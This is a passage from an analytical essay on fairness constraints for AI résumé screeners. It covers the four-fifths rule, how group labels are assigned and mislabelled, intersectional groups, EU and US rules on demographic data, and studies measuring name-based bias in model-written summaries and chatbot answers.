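and the constraint becomes $0.8\,\tilde q_A(\theta) - \tilde q_B(\theta) \le 0$. Raising one applicant's probability from 0.45 to 0.46 now changes the total slightly, so the training program can tell which direction helps. Most of the movement tends to come from borderline applicants, because a model's probabilities respond most to a change in its internal scores when they are near one half.

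This substitution can hide a large disparity. The expected rate is the right quantity if the employer draws each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. But most employers would want the same résumé to get the same answer every time, so they would take the more probable answer. Suppose the model gives every man a probability of 0.55 and every woman 0.45. The expected rates have a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the constraint, but the employer would interview every man and no women. Whoever trains the model therefore also has to count actual decisions, made the way the employer will make them.

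### Two ways to comply

The model can satisfy the inequality by recommending 240 people from group B, because 0.24 is four-fifths of 0.30. It can also do so by recommending only 275 from group A, because 0.22 is four-fifths of 0.275. The first option adds 20 interviews and the second removes 25. Both satisfy the constraint, so the rest of the training objective determines which one the model learns. If that objective penalizes weak recommendations more than missed strong candidates, cutting recommendations from group A may well produce the lower loss. An employer with room for exactly 520 interviews would have to combine the two, and the smallest change that works is to move 12 places from group A to group B.

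An employer that objects to levelling down can add a second constraint, such as a minimum for group A's selection rate. It has to think of this beforehand, because levelling down and levelling up can produce the same ratio.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a tool that leaves a trained model unchanged and applies a separate decision threshold to each group. In one test, conventional machine-learning models predicted which Lending Club loans would default, and the groups were four income bands (income is not a protected characteristic). Before the correction, one model flagged the lowest band as likely to default 2.778 times as often as the highest, although that band's actual default rate was 1.44 times as high. The correction brought the ratio to 0.973, close to parity, but the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% to about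 40% in every band, twice the 20% who actually defaulted.

A lender that rejected everyone the model flagged would have gone from approving more than 96% of each band to approving about 60%. The original rates were all high enough that the model would have passed the four-fifths rule on approvals without correction.

The parity requirement may not be the main cause of the rise. The tool also chose its thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching defaulters and clearing everyone else, whereas the original model used an ordinary cutoff. Narla acknowledges that the rise reflects both changes, and the study did not include the comparison that would separate them. I suspect the new objective caused much of it, because when only one loan in five defaults, maximising balanced accuracy favours flagging many more loans. The result is still a good reason to publish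 the selection rates next to the ratio. In Narla's test on farm loans, the ratio of flagging rates between partnerships and corporations moved from 0.653 to 1.042, while the largest gap between business types grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

### Where the cutoff falls

Many models produce a score, and the employer decides what score earns an interview. The ratio depends on that choice.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, collected real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They gave GPT-3.5 the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants and asked it to score each applicant from 1 to 5 for hiring. When only a 5 counted as selection, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, and women more often than men. With a cutoff of 4, it selected white applicants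 more often, and men and women at nearly equal rates. With a cutoff of 3, selection rates were nearly equal across both race and sex. The estimates were imprecise, so the reversal on race could be partly noise, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

However, the ratio depends on the cutoff mostly for arithmetic reasons that apply to any model. Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with group A's average a quarter of a standard deviation higher. A cutoff that admits 30% of group A gives a ratio of about 0.73. Lowering the cutoff to admit 80% of group A raises the ratio to about 0.90, and raising it to admit only 5% reduces the ratio to about 0.58. Meeting the constraint at one cutoff is therefore little assurance of meeting it at another, and an employer that raises its cutoff in a quiet season may violate the constraint without retraining the model.

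The ratio also cannot show why the groups differ. To investigate this, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, changing the name, pronouns and similar details to signal different races and sexes. Across eight language models, the versions with women's names scored moderately higher than those with men's, and the models generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately above white ones. So some of the differences came from the models' response to race and sex rather than from the applicants' qualifications.

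### From rule of thumb to definition

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to how computer scientists have used the rule. They trace the problem to a 2015 paper that said a dataset "has disparate impact" when one group's rate of favourable outcomes is no more than 0.8 times another's. In their account, this definition departs from the regulation by treating "evidence of" adverse impact as the definition of it, applying a rule for certain employment decisions to any decision, and using the majority group for comparison instead of the group with the highest rate.

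Using the majority group as the comparison, instead of the group with the highest rate, can reverse a result. If a model recommends 30% of white applicants, who are the majority, 40% of Asian applicants and 25% of Black applicants, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.83, which passes. The regulation requires a comparison with the highest rate, which is the Asian rate here, and that ratio is 0.63, which fails.

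Watkins and colleagues also point out that the ratio changes if one counts rejections instead of selections. The warehouse model rejects 70% of group A and 78% of group B, and 70 divided by 78 is 0.90, which would pass. The agencies knew about this problem. In one of the EEOC examples, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a passing ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies wrote that they would treat this as adverse impact.

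Software has spread the simplified version. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness toolkits in 2022 and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. One described 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", and another applied the same range to error rates, which the regulation does not mention. The seventh, Fairlearn, suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a user who had gone to another toolkit to get one.

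They are right that, in law, the rule offers no safe harbour, meaning a score that guarantees the employer will not be liable. In their answers, the agencies call it a rule of thumb that is "not intended as a legal definition", and courts give more weight to significance tests. The agencies also said that the rule does not tolerate up to 20% discrimination. Failing the test does not establish a violation either, since the employer may still prove business necessity. The EEOC (2023) guidance on AI selection tools carried a notice that it did not have the force of law.

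The rule is also a poor statistical test. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early study in *Management Science*, found that it can often produce large errors, both flagging groups whose true selection rates are equal and missing real differences. With 100 applicants in each group and a true selection rate of 26% for both, the ratio falls below 0.8 about a third of the time.

But the agencies had a sensible reason for preferring the four-fifths rule. With small samples, a significance test usually misses even a large real difference. If the true rates were 30% and 22%, a test on 100 applicants per group would detect the difference only about one time in four. The four-fifths rule is crude, but anyone with four numbers can apply it, including a rejected applicant's lawyer or a journalist, without having to trust the employer's choice of statistical model. The numbers have to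 be public, though, and only nineteen audits linked to New York City's law appeared in its first six months, according to Gaebler and colleagues.

I find this reply convincing for a test but much less so for a training constraint. The agencies chose 0.8 to direct their attention to serious discrepancies. In training, it becomes a target, and the constraint stops pushing the ratio up once it reaches 0.80. The employer would then have built in nearly the 20% tolerance that the agencies disclaimed. It makes more sense to train with a stricter limit and keep the four-fifths rule as an outside check.

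### Equal rates and equal errors

Demographic parity is the strict version of the same idea. It requires equal average outcomes across groups, $q_A = q_B$. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes the four-fifths rule as a relaxed form of parity with 20% slack. Neither criterion depends on who is qualified. As Carey and Wu note, a model could choose carefully among one group's applicants, pick at random from the other's and still satisfy parity.

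Equalized odds does take account of qualifications. It requires the model to recommend the same share of qualified applicants in each group (the true positive rate) and also the same share of unqualified ones (the false positive rate). The warehouse model might already meet this standard:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would do the job well | 400 | 240 |
| Of those, recommended | 240 (60%) | 144 (60%) |
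| Applicants who would not | 600 | 760 |
| Of those, recommended | 60 (10%) | 76 (10%) |
| Total recommended | 300 | 220 |

The model treats qualified applicants alike and unqualified applicants alike, but it fails the four-fifths rule because the groups have different base rates, meaning the shares who would do the job well. To see that this is no accident, let $T$ be the true positive rate, $F$ the false positive rate and $b$ a group's base rate. A group's selection rate is $Tb + F(1-b)$. If $T$ and $F$ are the same for both groups, then

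$$q_A - q_B = (T - F)(b_A - b_B).$$

When the base rates differ, the gap can be zero only if $T = F$. But then the model recommends qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so its recommendations are no more useful to the employer than choosing at random.

The four-fifths rule allows some difference in selection rates, so with these base rates a model can satisfy both the rule and equalized odds if $T$ is no more than 3.5 times $F$. Keeping $T$ at 60% means raising $F$ from 10% to about 17%, so the employer would interview about 97 more people who would not do the job well. If the model instead recommends 20 more qualified applicants from group B, bringing that group's recommendations to 240, the group's true positive rate becomes 68% and the model no longer satisfies equalized odds.

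A third standard requires recommendations to be equally reliable for each group. The recommendations here fail it, since 80% of the recommended applicants in group A would do the job well, compared with 65% in group B. Carey and Wu describe how this conflict arose in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that its false positive rates differed by race, while other researchers found that its predictions were about equally reliable across groups. Both findings were correct. No model can satisfy both standards except in special cases, such as equal base rates or perfect prediction.

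Equalized odds has the advantage of comparing equally qualified applicants, but it depends on knowing who would do the job well, and the recruiters may have misjudged that. If group B's true base rate is 30% instead of 24%, the model is passing over good applicants who were mislabeled as bad. The adverse-impact ratio doesn't need these labels. An employer that explains a low ratio by pointing to different base rates is in effect arguing business necessity, and has to prove it.

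## Deciding who belongs to which group

Every formula so far takes for granted that the employer knows which applicants belong to group A and which to group B. In practice somebody has to attach a label to each résumé before training starts. The training program uses the labels to sort each batch of résumés before it compares the groups' expected selection rates. The model never has to see the label in its prompt, and the employer can later use the finished model on applicants whose group it doesn't know. (Whether the employer may lawfully use race even in this way is a question for disparate-treatment law.)

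Most résumés arrive without such a label, and the labels that come with preference data usually describe somebody other than the applicant.

### Applicant, user and rater

In the warehouse screener example, the applicant is the person the text is about, the user is the recruiter who asks for the summary, and the rater is the person who compared pairs of summaries for the employer's preference data. Title VII protects the applicant from discrimination in the screener's recommendations. Discrimination law protects users when they are also the ones seeking something, as when a borrower asks a lender's chatbot which loans she could get.

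The best-known preference datasets with demographic information describe the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,500 crowdworkers and linked each rating to a profile of the rater. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up using the same data, the raters came from 75 countries and included British and American samples of 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gathered preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, who were told to follow their own opinions rather than a rubric.

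An engineer with this data can easily write a group constraint on raters, such as requiring the reward model to predict women's preferences as accurately as men's. Suppose the reward model predicts 72% of choices correctly for both sexes, so the measured gap is zero. If male and female raters both preferred summaries that praise an unbroken career, the tuned model will still score applicants with employment gaps lower, and it may recommend 30% of the male applicants and 21% of the female applicants.

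A constraint on users would make the tool equally helpful to male and female recruiters, which also does nothing for applicants. It would be the right constraint for the lender's chatbot, because the user is the borrower.

The choice of raters still matters because a reward model trained on ratings from one kind of person learns that kind of person's preferences, but Title VII does not regulate whose opinions shape the model. A rater dataset also cannot be converted into an applicant dataset afterwards, because most chatbot conversations are not about an applicant. The employer has to start with examples about people and find out which groups those people belong to.

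### Where the labels come from

The obvious way to find out which group people belong to is to ask them. In late 2005, the EEOC made self-identification its preferred method for recording race, in place of an employer's visual observation, and added a category for people of two or more races, according to a later rulemaking notice (EEOC, 2026). But some applicants decline to answer, and if those who expect discrimination decline more often, the measured rates will underrepresent them. The answers also depend on the list of categories, so the same workforce could produce different counts before and after the 2005 change.

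Researchers seldom have self-reports. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) note in *PopResume* that collections of real résumés typically omit demographic information for privacy reasons. They instead built 60,800 artificial résumés from American population statistics so that they would know each applicant's group. Their method assumes that a first name depends only on gender and age, and a surname only on race. A Black woman and a white woman of the same age therefore have the same chance of any given first name. In real life, many first names signal race, so a screener might seem less responsive to race on PopResume than on real applicants.

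Analysts who have real names and addresses often combine them with Bayes' rule. Let $g$ be a group, $s$ a surname and $z$ a neighbourhood. Then

$$P(g \mid s, z) = \frac{P(g \mid s)\,P(z \mid g)}{\sum_{h} P(h \mid s)\,P(z \mid h)}.$$

Suppose 60% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood that houses 2 of every 100,000 Black residents of the country and 6 of every 100,000 white residents. The probability that the applicant is Black is

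$$\frac{0.6 \times 2}{0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 6} = \frac{1.2}{3.6} \approx 0.33.$$

The surname alone suggested a Black applicant, but the address reversed the guess. If the neighbourhood figures were swapped, the probability would be about 0.82. An analyst who turns these probabilities into labels will mislabel a third of the people in the first neighbourhood and 18% of those in the second, even if every input is exact. The formula also assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which is false if, for example, Black families with a particular surname are concentrated in a few cities.

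Dialect is a weaker clue. A classifier can look for features of African American English in a chat log or an interview transcript, but many Black people use formal English when they apply for jobs, and some people who use the dialect are not Black. Résumés contain hardly any dialect. The classifier would therefore miss most Black applicants, and the ones it found would be unrepresentative of the group.

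An employer can also have the language model guess each applicant's group. Banks and colleagues describe how a lending model that never receives race can in effect infer it from applicants' shops, banks and census tracts, and a language model can use similar clues. But if the model associates weak applications with group B, it will tend to label weak applications as group B, and the employer will then measure a gap that the labelling helped to create. The employer should at least label applicants with a different model from the one it is testing, although models trained on similar text may share the association.

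An error rate for any of these methods holds only for the population in which it was measured. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of group B and wrongly flags 5% of group A. If half the pool is group B, 94% of the people it flags belong to group B, but that falls to 46% if only 5% of the pool is group B. An employer therefore needs self-reports from a sample of its own applicants, at least to measure how often its guesses are wrong.

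### What wrong labels do to the measured gap

Suppose a share $a$ of the people labelled A really belong to group A, and a share $b$ of those labelled B really belong to group B. If the errors have nothing to do with who gets recommended, each labelled group is a mixture of the two real ones, and subtracting one mixture from the other gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (a + b - 1)(q_A - q_B).$$

The warehouse model recommended 30% of group A and 22% of group B, an adverse-impact ratio of 0.73. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.7$, the employer would measure 29.2% and 24.4%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 4.8 and the ratio rises to 0.84, so a model that fails the four-fifths rule passes it because of bad labels.

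Errors can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose the labeller recognises only the 600 members of group B who live in segregated neighbourhoods and counts the other 400 as group A. The model recommends 17% of the 600 and 29.5% of the 400. The true rate for group B is still 22%, but the employer would measure 17% for group B and 29.9% for group A, a gap of almost 13 points. Surname-and-address methods are prone to this kind of error because where people live is connected to schooling and earlier jobs as well as to race.

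If the employer has a sample with self-reported group membership, it can estimate $a$ and $b$ and divide the measured gap by $a + b - 1$, which is 0.6 in the first example. A 3-point limit on the measured gap would then allow a true gap of up to 5 points. The correction magnifies sampling error by the same factor, and it becomes useless as $a + b$ approaches 1.

Training undermines the correction, which assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to recommendations. The résumé contains the surname and address that the labeller used, so the model can satisfy the constraint by favouring applicants whose surnames and addresses suggest group B, whatever group they belong to. If 30% of the people labelled B are really in group A, about three in ten of the extra recommendations could go to them, while members of group B whom the labeller missed gain nothing. The measured gap would close faster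 than the true one, and an estimate of the labels' accuracy made before training would no longer correct for the difference. The employer therefore has to check the tuned model against self-reports again.

### Combinations of characteristics

A model can treat women fairly on average, and Black applicants fairly on average, while treating Black women badly. Suppose 250 applicants fall into each combination of two races and two sexes:

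| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants recommended | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Black applicants recommended | 36% | 24% | 30% |
| Both races | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Separate constraints on race and sex would show no gap, even though Black women are selected at two-thirds the rate of white women. A federal court faced the same problem in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976) and refused to let Black women combine their race and sex claims. Later courts have been more receptive to combined claims.

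The number of combinations grows by multiplication. Five racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make 10 groups. Dividing each by whether the applicant is at least forty makes 20, and by disability 40. Meanwhile the smallest groups become tiny. The standard error of a selection rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

so a group a quarter of the size has twice the error. At a selection rate of 26%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for a group of 1,000 applicants, 6.9 points for a group of 40, and almost 14 points for a group of 10. A 3-point limit means very little for the last two.

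Testing many small groups also makes false alarms nearly certain. If a model recommends 26% of every group in the long run and is tested on ten groups of 40 applicants, the lowest measured rate will typically be around 15% and the highest around 37% by chance alone, for an adverse-impact ratio of about 0.4. A program that trained against those figures would be fitting the model to random variation. Small groups can also be missing from training batches. If a group makes up 2% of the applicants, about 27% of random batches of 64 résumés contain none of its members, so the program has to sample that group more heavily or carry its average over from earlier batches.

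The employer can reduce the number of constraints by comparing each group, in both directions, with a single reference group. For $K$ groups this takes $2(K-1)$ inequalities, which is 18 for 10 groups and 78 for 40. Comparing every ordered pair takes $K(K-1)$, or 90 and 1,560. However, using a reference group allows larger differences between the other groups. If every group is within 3 points of the reference, two groups on opposite sides of it can be 6 points apart. For ratios, a floor of 0.8 against the reference guarantees only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between other groups, so guaranteeing 0.8 between every pair requires a floor of about 0.89.

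The largest group is the steadiest reference because its rate has the least sampling error. The four-fifths rule instead uses the group with the highest rate, which may well be a small group whose rate is high by chance. It makes sense to use the largest group as the reference in training and keep the highest-rate comparison for the outside check. For groups of a few dozen people, the employer would do better to pool several years of applications and publish the uncertainty than to impose a tight limit.

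### Keeping the labels away from the developer

The firm that tunes a model often lacks sensitive data about applicants, who may prefer it that way. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that splits the work between a developer and an auditor. The developer holds examples labelled with the correct answers for the task, while the auditor holds separate, similar examples labelled with the sensitive characteristic. Both start from the same pre-trained model with frozen weights $W_0$, and each trains an adapter, a small correction $\Delta W$ added to those weights. They exchange adapters but do not share their data or the final layers that turn the model's internal signals into predictions.

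The researchers tried three ways of using the auditor's adapter. In "sensitive unlearning", the auditor trains an adapter that is good at predicting the characteristic, and the developer subtracts a scaled version of it from the model before tuning. In adversarial training the two sides take turns: the auditor's updates make the characteristic harder to predict, and the developer's updates improve the task. The last method, orthogonality loss, leaves the auditor's adapter out of the finished model. The developer adds a penalty meant to stop its own adapter from using the same directions as the auditor's. (The formula as printed pulls the product of the two adapters towards the identity matrix, where an orthogonality penalty would pull it towards zero. That may be a misprint, but anyone implementing the method should check.)

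They tested these methods on photographs of faces, using an image model with 86.6 million parameters and gender as the sensitive characteristic. One task was to detect baldness and another was to tell whether a person was over forty.

| Method | Gap in true positive rates (baldness) | Ratio of selection rates (age) | Accuracy (age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 0.433 | 0.539 | 0.897 |
| Sensitive unlearning | 0.429 | 0.529 | 0.891 |
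| Adversarial training | 0.025 | 0.580 | 0.872 |
| Orthogonality loss | 0.017 | 0.534 | 0.899 |

Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that orthogonality loss consistently reduces bias while maintaining or improving performance. In their striking baldness result, the women's true positive rate is probably based on very few photographs, because the ordinary model called women bald at only 0.4% of the rate for men. On the age task, orthogonality loss barely changed the ratio of selection rates. This may not be a fault, since the men in the photographs may really have been older, but the method would do little for an employer that needs a higher adverse-impact ratio. Adversarial training raised the ratio slightly but reduced accuracy somewhat.

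The scheme also prevents anyone from checking a numerical limit, because only the auditor has the labels and only the developer has the classifier's final layer. A real employer would have to let the auditor run the complete model. The privacy protection is incomplete too, because an adapter trained to detect gender contains information about how to do so, which a developer with a few labelled photographs might be able to exploit. The study does not show that the approach carries over to language models, where signs of group membership appear throughout the text.

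### Permission to hold the data

European law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. A new Article 4a of the AI Act, in the final text published by the Council of the EU (2026), makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives July 27, 2026 as the date the article takes effect. Article 4a replaces a provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems, and extends the exception to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

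The processing must be "strictly necessary", which the Council and Parliament substituted for the Commission's "necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The organisation must also meet six conditions. It must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit re-use and pseudonymise the data, control and document access, and let no other party have the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and it must record why it needed the data.

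A Rotterdam warehouse employer could therefore use ethnicity data to fine-tune its screener, but it would first have to explain why artificial résumés like those in PopResume were not enough. Its best argument is that it cannot measure its own applicants' selection rates with artificial résumés. The deletion rule suits a single correction better than continuing supervision, because an employer that has deleted its labels must collect new ones if the gap reopens. Since others may not access the data, exchanging adapters is an attractive alternative, but regulators have not yet settled whether sharing an adapter trained on sensitive data counts as passing that data on. The article permits but does not require bias correction for deployers and for systems outside the high-risk class.

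The United States is moving towards collecting less demographic data on workers. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending its EEO-1 to EEO-6 workforce reports and the related record-keeping. On the main form, EEO-1, companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex and by race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The EEOC argues that collecting this information from every large employer, without any allegation against them, may be unconstitutional and may encourage employers to discriminate to improve their figures. It would still request records when investigating a particular charge. Critics quoted in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) say the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination.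 The agency has historically used the reports to set its enforcement priorities.

Law360's *EEOC Plan To End Data Surveys Draws About 3K Comments* reported sharp disagreement over the plan when the comment period closed in August. The workforce demographic reports remain mandatory until the EEOC adopts a final rule. Some states would keep their own reporting requirements, including California, Minnesota, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements*.

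Losing the EEO-1 data would have little direct effect on fine-tuning, because EEO-1 counts employees, and a constraint on a screener needs labels for applicants, including those the employer turned away. The record-keeping requirement in the employee-selection guidelines matters more for applicants. DirectEmployers notes that this requirement is separate from the proposal, but the EEOC plans to withdraw those guidelines as well. If both plans succeed, employers could still ask applicants for their race and sex, but fewer federal rules would give them a reason to, and more employers would guess from names and addresses.

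### Groups that no statute names

A model may also disadvantage people who share no legally protected characteristic. The warehouse screener might learn to mark down résumés laid out in two columns, or applicants who worked for companies that later closed. These applicants form a group only because the model treats them alike. They are unlikely to know the group exists, which makes it hard for them to organise or sue.

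Sometimes a seemingly irrelevant feature is a proxy for a protected characteristic. If a model penalizes two-column résumés and older applicants use that layout more often, existing disparate-impact law can apply, although it is disputed whether job applicants can bring such claims based on age. An auditor can find these cases by comparing the model's rejections with applicants' self-reported age, race and sex, without guessing in advance which feature is responsible.

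Deciding is harder when a model penalizes a feature unrelated to any protected group. If one recruiter dislikes two-column résumés, an applicant loses one interview, but if a widely sold screener has the same quirk, that person could lose interviews at hundreds of firms. The applicant can't discover the reason or avoid it by applying elsewhere. This is an argument for legal protection, and some existing law leaves room for it. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds governments, ends its list of prohibited grounds with "other status".

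Every selection rule disadvantages some group of people. Discrimination statutes list particular characteristics largely because of a history of exclusion, and a law that protected every statistical cluster equally would make almost any hiring criterion suspect. Such a law also could not be written as a group constraint, because twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million combinations, most of which would contain nobody in a pool of several thousand applicants.

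A better rule for these cases would require the maker of a widely used screener to show that the features driving its rejections relate to the job, whoever they exclude. This resembles the business necessity test, but without requiring proof of a disparity first. It would cover the applicant with two columns, but vendors would have to identify what drives their models' recommendations, which is still difficult for a large neural network.

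## Measuring benefit and harm in open-ended text

Once every résumé has a group label, the employer still needs a number to average within each group. A recommendation supplies one, because each applicant counts as 1 if the model recommends them and 0 if it does not. A summary or a piece of advice has no such value, so somebody has to assign it one. Let $b(x,y)$ be the benefit of response $y$ to the person whom prompt $x$ concerns. Each group's number is then

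$$B_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,b(x,y)\,],$$

the average benefit over the group's prompts and the policy's responses. A group constraint takes the form $|B_A - B_B| \le \epsilon$. With a yes-or-no recommendation, $B_g$ is just the selection rate. With free text, the constraint protects people only as well as $b$ tracks what they gain or lose.

### Scoring the text itself

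The easiest measure to use for $b$ is a standard score of text quality. For summaries, engineers often use ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the model's summary.

In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) tested whether equal ROUGE scores lead to equal decisions. They had GPT-4o write 250 résumés for a social worker's job, without names or any mention of race. They then made four copies of each, one with a stereotypically white name, one Black, one Asian and one Hispanic. Five small models summarised every copy, and a much larger model wrote the reference summaries. For each model, the four groups' average ROUGE scores differed by at most 0.02. Llama-2-7B scored highest overall, so an employer that relied on ROUGE might well have chosen it.

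Another language model then played the hiring manager and used the summaries to choose whom to interview. When it read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose white candidates about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic candidates, although the underlying résumés were identical. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2 points.

The simulated manager also received the names, so it could have introduced the bias itself. To check, Zollo and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names, then added the names to the summaries. The manager's choices became much less biased, which suggests that most of the bias came from the summaries.

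One pair of summaries of the same résumé by another model, Qwen-2, shows what ROUGE misses. The summary for "John Harris" named two of his previous jobs, and he got an interview. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" left out both job titles and was about a quarter shorter, and he did not get one. But the second summary had the higher ROUGE score, at 0.42 against 0.33. ROUGE counts a matching phrase about Microsoft Office as much as one about running an outreach programme.

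Zollo and colleagues used a model as the manager, and they don't present the 5-point figure as an estimate of what human managers would do. With 250 résumés per group, 5 points is about a dozen interviews. The experiment shows that a model can pass a test of equal text quality and still produce summaries that lead a reader to unequal decisions. The researchers suggest measures more specific to the job, such as how positive a summary is, how long it is, and whether it mentions emotional intelligence and reliability. Gemma-2-2B did better than Llama-2-7B on all of these. But they compared only five models on one occupation, so an employer hiring warehouse supervisors would have to find out which words matter to its own managers.

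### Measuring the decision that follows

The employer could instead define $b(x,y)$ as the probability that a manager who reads summary $y$ will interview the applicant. The group's number is then a selection rate again, so the adverse-impact ratio applies to it directly.

The probabilities are hard to estimate because training produces far more summaries than managers could read. A simulated manager can process them all, but the policy may learn phrases that raise the simulator's estimates without influencing a human reader, much as it can exploit a reward model. The employer would need its own managers to judge a sample of summaries before training and a fresh sample afterwards. It should also show some managers the same summary under different names, to separate the summary's effect from the managers' own bias.

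Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, looked for features of the text that could stand in for a manager's judgment. They chose reading ease, reading time, positive or negative tone, subjectivity, and the regard a summary shows for the applicant. In a study with human-resources staff, these features were good proxies for the staff's preferences. The researchers then varied the names and extracurricular activities on résumés to suggest Black or white men or women, and had six language models summarise each version. For each feature, they tested statistically whether the average score changed with the group. On the worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, about 17% of the tests for race found a significant difference. Almost none of the tests for sex did on any model.

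The 17% is a share of tests and does not measure how many applicants lost out or by how much. Like $z$, it would tend to rise with the number of résumés tested, so it would make a poor limit for training.

Many hiring systems also rank résumés against a job posting before anyone summarises them. A shortlist is close to an allocative decision, so Seshadri and colleagues could measure which résumés were selected. They defined "exclusion" as the share of shortlisted résumés that drop off the list when the name changes. With a shortlist of five, nearly half dropped off, but typing errors, lost line breaks or swapping in another name from the same group sometimes had a comparable effect. The ranking models were brittle, and exclusion does not distinguish brittleness from bias because it ignores which group takes the vacated place.

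Their other measure, the make-up of the shortlist, does show which groups benefit. They shortlisted the top 10% of résumés for each job. With a model from Cohere, white women were most often the largest group, for 48% of postings, against 4% for Black men. With a model from Mistral, white men were the largest group for 73% of postings and white women for 5%. Because the models favour different groups, an employer that switched suppliers could reverse the disparity in its shortlists without noticing.

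### Fairness to the person asking

When people use chatbots for their own affairs, the relevant comparison is between users. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI called this first-person fairness. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), they used ChatGPT's ability to store a user's name to run a counterfactual test, which compares outputs when only a group signal changes. They replayed the opening messages of real conversations with different names attached, and another language model compared the answers. The study covered six OpenAI models and millions of chats.

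"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" reports no significant differences in accuracy or other measures of quality between responses to users with different names. The study also counted pairs of responses that showed a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor, and subtracted pairs that showed the reverse to correct for random variation. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% of pairs overall, but it exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Across four models, biases were 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had evidently removed much of the bias, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

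These results are reassuring about names, but they describe models from 2024, and a name swap cannot detect unequal service that depends on how people write or what they ask about. The grading model agreed with human raters less closely on race than on gender. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not determine how the differences affected people's lives.

Later audits looked for subtler differences, with mixed success. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked two older models for career advice on behalf of eight kinds of professional. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more for a younger man than for an older woman born in the United States. The difference was at most one extra "might" or "could" in every two answers. The evidence for it is also weak, because the researchers compared every pair of identities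 on four measures for both models, a total of 224 comparisons, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would make about 11 of those significant at the 5% level.

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, examined how five models explained identical decisions about people with different names, ages or religions. All eight measures of style and content showed highly significant disparities, but the test was only whether the absolute difference between two explanations was above zero. It nearly always is, because almost any change to a prompt alters the wording a little. The signed differences are more informative, and they are mixed. Explanations were on average 17 words longer for women than for men, but their length did not differ significantly by race. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, though this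 result comes from only eight scenarios. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

Veldanda's design lacks a baseline for ordinary variation between answers. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its measure, FiSCo. FiSCo splits each answer into claims and scores the similarity of two answers by the share of each one's claims that the other supports. If gender makes no difference, an answer to a man and an answer to a woman should be about as similar as two answers to women. Significantly lower similarity suggests that the model responds to gender. The significance test probably overstates the certainty, because it treats the pairs as independent even though ten answers per group produce 190 pairs from only 20 answers.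 FiSCo would suit a constraint that answers should not depend on group, but it cannot supply $b$, because a low score is the same whether the women's answers are better or worse than the men's.

Even a well-measured difference in tone may not show which group was treated better. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) proposes counting hedges along with "boosters" such as "definitely", but confident advice is better for the user only if it is right. In exploratory data on vulnerable conversations, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs more often than with men's. That agreement might feel supportive, but it might also leave a harmful belief unchallenged. A developer who equalised either count would therefore not know which users the change had helped.

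### Which differences could be a legal injury

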